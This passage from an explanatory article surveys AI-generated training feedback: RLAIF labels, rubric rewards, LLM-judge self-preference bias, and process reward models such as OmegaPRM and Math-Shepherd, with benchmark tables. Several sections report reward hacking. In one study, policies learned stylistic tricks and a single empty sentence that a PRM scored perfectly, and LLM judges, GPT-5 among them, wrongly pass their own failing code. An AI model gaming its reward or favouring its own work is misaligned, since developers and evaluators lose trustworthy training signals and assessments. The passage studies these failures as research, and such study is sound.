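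This approach matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human labels on Anthropic's dialogue data and the Reddit summaries, the two sources that Lee and colleagues also used. Policies trained on the corrected data beat policies trained on only human labels, which Xu and colleagues credit to careful data selection. If the same share held for all 92,000 summary comparisons, people would label about 5,500 to 6,400 of them. At the RLAIF paper's prices, the human labels would cost roughly $4,000 instead of $62,000, and the AI labels would be an additional cost.

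This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' failure to gain anything from mixing the two kinds of label, because the two experiments combined them differently. Lee and colleagues added AI labels, including mistaken ones, to a full set of human labels, whereas Xu and colleagues started with AI labels and had people correct the doubtful ones. The evidence so far favours using people to correct AI labels over adding AI labels to human ones.

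### From preference labels to rubrics

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the use of AI feedback spread from labelling preference pairs to evaluating models and, more recently, to scoring answers against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, covers the use of rubrics as rewards in tasks where no program can check the answer. It also reports that training with rubrics for open-ended questions and automatic checks for closed ones outperformed training with either alone.

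In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own weighted criteria. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might be that the reply tells the user to call an ambulance (5 points), asks when the pain began (2) and avoids jargon (1). A reply that meets only the first and third criteria earns 6 of the 8 points, so its reward is 0.75 if the reward is the share of points earned.

A d-RLAIF labeler would instead give the reply one overall rating, using the same instructions for every prompt of that kind. Both methods score one answer at a time, so neither has the position bias that affected the RLAIF paper's paired labels. With a rubric, a developer can see why a reply got its score and can change one criterion without changing the others. A single rating, such as 7.7, doesn't show what lowered the score. However, d-RLAIF doesn't need new criteria for each prompt, and its expected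 score can reflect small differences that a few yes-or-no verdicts would miss.

Rubrics don't remove a judge's bias towards its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether code would pass specific tests, so that each verdict was either right or wrong. GPT-5 was correct 97% of the time, but when code failed a test, it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models. Most other judges showed a much smaller bias. In a separate test on following instructions, self-preference was far worse when judges compared two answers than when they used rubrics or gave direct scores, which were about equal. Moving from paired labels to d-RLAIF, which uses direct scores, may therefore already bring most of the reduction in self-preference that rubrics offer.

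A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and seven of the eight still did so without a rubric. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding the names offers little protection.

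Self-preference should harm d-RLAIF training less than it harms a comparison between models. In d-RLAIF, all the answers come from one policy, so a bonus that the labeler gives to every answer equally doesn't change which ones training reinforces. The risk is that the labeler overrates answers that show some of the policy's habits.

There is little evidence that rubric methods descend from the RLAIF paper. *Rubrics as Rewards* presents its approach as an extension of rewards based on checkable answers. The RLAIF paper's documented influence is on work about AI labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, cites it as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost. Xu and colleagues cite it for its method and for that method's dependence on a capable labeler.

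Reward models also remain in use. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that strong judges handle unfamiliar answers better than reward models trained on human preferences, which supports the argument for d-RLAIF. But such judges cost far more to run, so the researchers propose using one only when the reward model is uncertain.

People still label difficult pairs, and they now write many of the standards that models apply. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants that Pombal and colleagues used, has 5,000 cases and 48,562 human-written criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that expert rubrics were first used to evaluate models on demanding professional work, and that rubrics were used in training later. People may not always write the criteria, since one system in the rubric survey draws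 them from web pages. It is difficult for outsiders to establish how the largest AI companies divide this work between people and models because, as Li and colleagues point out, the training data of most language models is undisclosed.

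## OmegaPRM: marking the steps of a solution without human annotators

AI labelers and rubrics are for tasks where no program can tell whether an answer is right. Many mathematics problems are easier to grade, because a program can compare the final answer with a known one. But this comparison doesn't show where the mistake is in a wrong solution, and it passes a solution whose errors cancel out. The OmegaPRM paper, which Rastogi co-wrote at Google DeepMind, describes a way to mark each step without human annotators.

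### Grading answers and grading steps

Outcome supervision trains a reward model on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on whether each step is right, which produces a process reward model (PRM). If a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 4, process supervision labels steps 1 to 3 as correct and step 4 as wrong, whereas outcome supervision only labels the whole solution as failed.

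In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected such labels from people, and OpenAI paid for the work. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions.

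The labelers had to be able to follow competition mathematics. Each first marked 30 test questions, and the team admitted only those who agreed with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time. It kept testing them and removed people whose work got worse. The team left about a quarter of the labels out of the training set because they served as quality checks or the labeler could not finish the task. To get more from each label, the team mostly showed people wrong solutions that its current PRM had rated highly.

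The PRM beat both majority voting and an outcome-trained reward model at picking correct solutions. Its picks were correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, a test set now called MATH500. Lightman and colleagues also see a safety benefit in process supervision because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, while a model rewarded only for outcomes may learn to exploit the way outcomes are checked.

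### Step labels from final answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to derive step labels from final answers. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a language model continues the partial solution several times, each time through to a final answer. Each continuation is a rollout, and a program compares its result with the reference answer. The estimate is

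MC = correct rollouts / all rollouts

where MC stands for Monte Carlo, the usual name for estimation by random sampling. If six of eight rollouts reach the reference answer, MC is 0.75. A "soft" label uses this number directly, while a "hard" label counts the step as correct if even one rollout succeeds.

In RLAIF, a model judges which of two answers is better. OmegaPRM labels a step as good only if it leads to the reference answer, and no model or person judges the step itself. The safety argument for process supervision therefore doesn't carry over, because nobody has endorsed the reasoning.

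Wang and colleagues hand-labelled 160 steps from solutions to the school-level problems in the GSM8K dataset. Hard labels from four rollouts were right for 86% of these steps. Using more rollouts made the hard labels less accurate, because a wrong step had more chances to reach the right answer by luck. If each rollout from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the step is labelled correct 34% of the time with four rollouts and 57% with eight.

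### Finding the first error

Sampling rollouts after every step takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, an algorithm that reduces this computation by using binary search to find only the first error. Lightman and colleagues had found that locating the first error was enough for training a PRM. OmegaPRM samples rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If any rollout succeeds, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second. If all fail, it searches the first half.

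Take a solution cut into 16 pieces, with the first error in piece 11 and eight rollouts per check:

1. After piece 8, some rollouts succeed, so the error lies in pieces 9 to 16.
2. After piece 12, all fail, so it lies in pieces 9 to 12.
3. After piece 10, some succeed, leaving pieces 11 and 12.
4. After piece 11, all fail, so piece 11 contains the error.

This takes four checks and 32 rollouts, whereas checking after every piece would take 128 rollouts. The saving grows with the length of the solution, since doubling the number of pieces adds only one check. However, if even one rollout from a flawed first half reaches the correct answer by chance, the search continues in the wrong half.

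OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts, storing them in a tree where each branching point is a partial solution and the branches are different ways to continue it. Each failed rollout is a new wrong solution with its own first error to find. The algorithm picks a stored rollout, searches it for the first error, adds the rollouts from that search to the tree and repeats, up to 100 times per question.

To choose the next rollout, it uses the score

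Q = α^(1−MC) × β^(length/L)

where MC belongs to the partial solution from which the rollout started and length is the rollout's length in tokens. Luo and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.9 and L to 500. For a 500-token rollout from a point where six of eight attempts succeeded, Q is 0.5^0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.76. If only two of eight had succeeded, it would be about 0.54. The rule therefore favours wrong answers that started from promising positions, where the model made a mistake it could usually avoid. This adapts Lightman and colleagues' practice of showing labelers convincing wrong solutions. The β term counts against long rollouts, and a separate bonus steers the search towards parts of the tree that it has rarely visited.

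Rollouts are least informative when a question is far too hard or too easy for the model, because it may then fail after a correct step or reach the right answer despite a wrong one. Luo and colleagues had the model attempt each of the 12,000 training questions 32 times and dropped those it always or never solved.

With the same computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, 75 times as many as the 200,000 from the step-by-step method. Binary search saves only a factor of four in the example above, so reusing rollouts probably accounts for much of the rest. The team trained its PRM on 1.5 million of these labels, chosen at random.

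### How much the PRM added

Luo and colleagues used the PRM to choose among finished answers, not to train a policy. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and each counts as a vote for its final answer. In plain majority voting, all votes count equally, while in the PRM version each vote is weighted by the product of the solution's step scores. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

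| Method | MATH500, Gemini Pro | MATH500, Gemma 2 27B | GSM8K, Gemini Pro | GSM8K, Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without voting | 51.0 | 42.3 | 86.4 | 74.0 |
| Majority of 64 | 67.2 | 54.7 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| PRM from public Math-Shepherd labels | 67.2 | 57.4 | 92.7 | 90.5 |
| PRM from the team's own step-by-step rollouts | 67.2 | 55.2 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| PRM from human labels (PRM800K) | 67.6 | 57.2 | 92.9 | 91.7 |
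| PRM from OmegaPRM labels | 69.4 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 92.2 |

The abstract reports that Gemini Pro's score on MATH500 rose from 51% to 69.4%. Plain voting accounted for 16.2 of those 18.4 points, and the PRM added the other 2.2. OmegaPRM beat the PRM trained on human labels by 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500. For Gemma 2, the lead was one point, or five problems. Leads this small could be due to chance on any one test, but OmegaPRM came first in all four columns, so it probably has a modest advantage.

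It is less clear that the advantage comes from better labels. The human labels in PRM800K are for solutions by a GPT-4 model, whose mistakes may differ from Gemini's. Luo and colleagues made their labels by sampling from Gemini, and had nearly twice as many. Wang and colleagues, whose automatic labels beat PRM800K, gave the mismatch between models and their larger quantity of data as the likely reasons. A fair test would have people mark Gemini's solutions. Luo and colleagues leave a full comparison of human and automatic labels to future work.

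They also write in the abstract that the process runs "without any human intervention or supervision", but they title one of their limitations "Human supervision is still necessary". Both statements are partly true, because nobody marks the steps but each question needs a reference answer. The method therefore doesn't work for open-ended tasks. The human contribution is small compared with the output, since 1.5 million labels from at most 12,000 questions is at least 125 labels per reference answer.

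### What a rollout label measures

The strongest criticism came from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that rollouts measure whether a model is likely to succeed from a given point, not whether the last step was correct. A capable model may recover from a wrong step, and a weak one may fail even when the step was right.

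They trained PRMs from the same 7B model on three kinds of label. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once using rollouts and once using a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, as a judge. The third kind came from humans, in about 264,000 examples from PRM800K. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where a PRM has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none, and on best-of-8, where it picks one of eight solutions and only the final answer counts.

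| Training labels | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues manually checked solutions with correct answers and found that many contained faulty reasoning, especially on harder problems. A PRM that overlooks such faults is not penalized in best-of-8, while a stricter one may reject a correct answer. In ProcessBench, a PRM trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels caught only 3.8% of the flawed solutions with correct answers, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K.

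This weakens the evidence for OmegaPRM, because Luo and colleagues' main results also count only final answers. Their PRM reached 70.1% accuracy on individual steps, but they gave no such figure for a PRM trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues sampled rollouts at every step and didn't test OmegaPRM, so its selection rule and question filter may help, but its labels still depend on the same estimate of future success.

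Zhang and colleagues still used automatic labels, but they kept only solutions for which the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their final 7B model, trained on a larger filtered set, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on human labels. So a PRM trained on automatic labels can find errors better than one trained on PRM800K, but the best evidence for this comes from combining rollouts with a judge that reads the steps.

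### Training on checkable answers

While the Qwen team was improving step labels, DeepSeek trained a strong reasoning model without them. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded their first model, R1-Zero, only for correct results and a required format. They used no learned reward model for reasoning, on either outcomes or steps, because they had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs and because retraining the reward model would have taken more computation. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

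The team had tried both PRMs and tree search, the two techniques OmegaPRM combines, for its own purposes. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it dropped PRMs because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. It also dropped tree search for finding answers, partly because the model that guides the search is hard to train. OmegaPRM uses tree search more narrowly, only to produce training labels, and has reference answers to guide it.

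DeepSeek still used learned rewards for general helpfulness. It trained the final R1 model with a reward model that had learned from 66,000 response pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3, which is effectively RLAIF, though DeepSeek didn't call it that. The team used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Mistral followed a similar approach for its own reasoning model, described in *Magistral*. (The Abhinav Rastogi listed on that paper may be a different person.) A response in the wrong format scores 0. A correctly formatted one scores 0.1, plus 0.9 if its answer matches the reference and another 0.1 if the problem, reasoning and answer are all in the same language. Very long responses lose up to 0.1. For programming problems, the code has to pass 20 tests.

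Training compares several responses to the same problem. If one response earns a reward of 1.1 and three earn 0.2, the average is 0.425. The first response is 0.675 above the average and becomes more probable, while the others are 0.225 below it and become less probable. When all the responses are right or all are wrong, comparing them gives no information about correctness. The team leaves out groups in which every response earns the same reward.

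This method avoids step labels but depends heavily on the choice of problems. Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems. It removed incomplete, multi-part and proof problems, among others, which left 501,000. It then removed those that were too easy, apparently unsolvable or probably wrong, which left 38,000. The team used a trained model to check the reference answers, usually the only part of the process left to people. If most of the model's attempts agreed on a different answer, the team assumed that the reference might be wrong and dropped the problem.

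MATH500 can no longer be used to tell which approach is better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on it in January 2025 with one answer per problem, while OmegaPRM scored 69.4% with 64 answers per problem. The underlying models differ too much for these scores to be a fair comparison of the training methods, but a benchmark with less than 3 percentage points left to gain can't measure much of a PRM's effect.

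### Reward hacking and the case for PRMs in 2026

Experiments have since supported DeepSeek's worry about exploitation. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small policy on AIME problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. With one PRM, from the company Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. On new problems, rewording the policy's solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in reward, so a large part of what the policy had learned was style.

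The other PRM was the Qwen team's 7B model, which did so well on ProcessBench. The policy trained against it learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. The PRM gave this a perfect score because the sentence contains no error. Evidently, a PRM that is good at finding mistakes in ordinary solutions isn't necessarily safe to train against.

The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model would struggle with AIME problems under any reward. Wang and colleagues had earlier raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0% by training it on step scores, compared with 31.3% using a learned outcome reward. But the collapse into one empty sentence is a real failure, and checking the final answer would have caught it. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with final-answer checks. *Adversarial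 Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) tries to make the PRM itself more robust by training it against a second model that inserts subtle errors into correct steps.

The argument for rewarding steps is still good when a model almost never reaches the right answer. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 responses will contain no success 98% of the time, so rewarding only final answers provides almost no training signal. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, demonstrated the problem by rewarding models only for producing an exact film quotation. A model that produced it about 3.5% of the time at first learned to do so reliably, but one that started at 0.5% never did.

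They found that rewards for partial progress can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before, provided the rewards are accurate. For mathematics, they tested this on one AIME problem, using a judge that gave credit for five known parts of the solution. Developers rarely have such a detailed answer key, so the experiment shows the value of an ideal PRM more than that of existing ones.

PRMs are also still useful for choosing among finished answers, as in Luo and colleagues' tests, because the policy isn't learning to exploit them there. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes their spread to programming, translation, medicine and web navigation. Outside mathematics, though, people and models may not agree on what makes a step good. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies models that search for information before answering. A model judge labelled the steps,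 and the team's own marks agreed with it 84% of the time on a sample of 50 solutions. When a stronger model checked the labels, agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for answers but only 0.12 for reasoning steps.

Some steps can be labeled without rollouts or judges. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses Z3 and Isabelle, programs that check logic and proofs, to label steps as valid or invalid. These labels don't depend on whether a model happens to recover from a mistake, but the reasoning first has to be in a formal language the programs can read.
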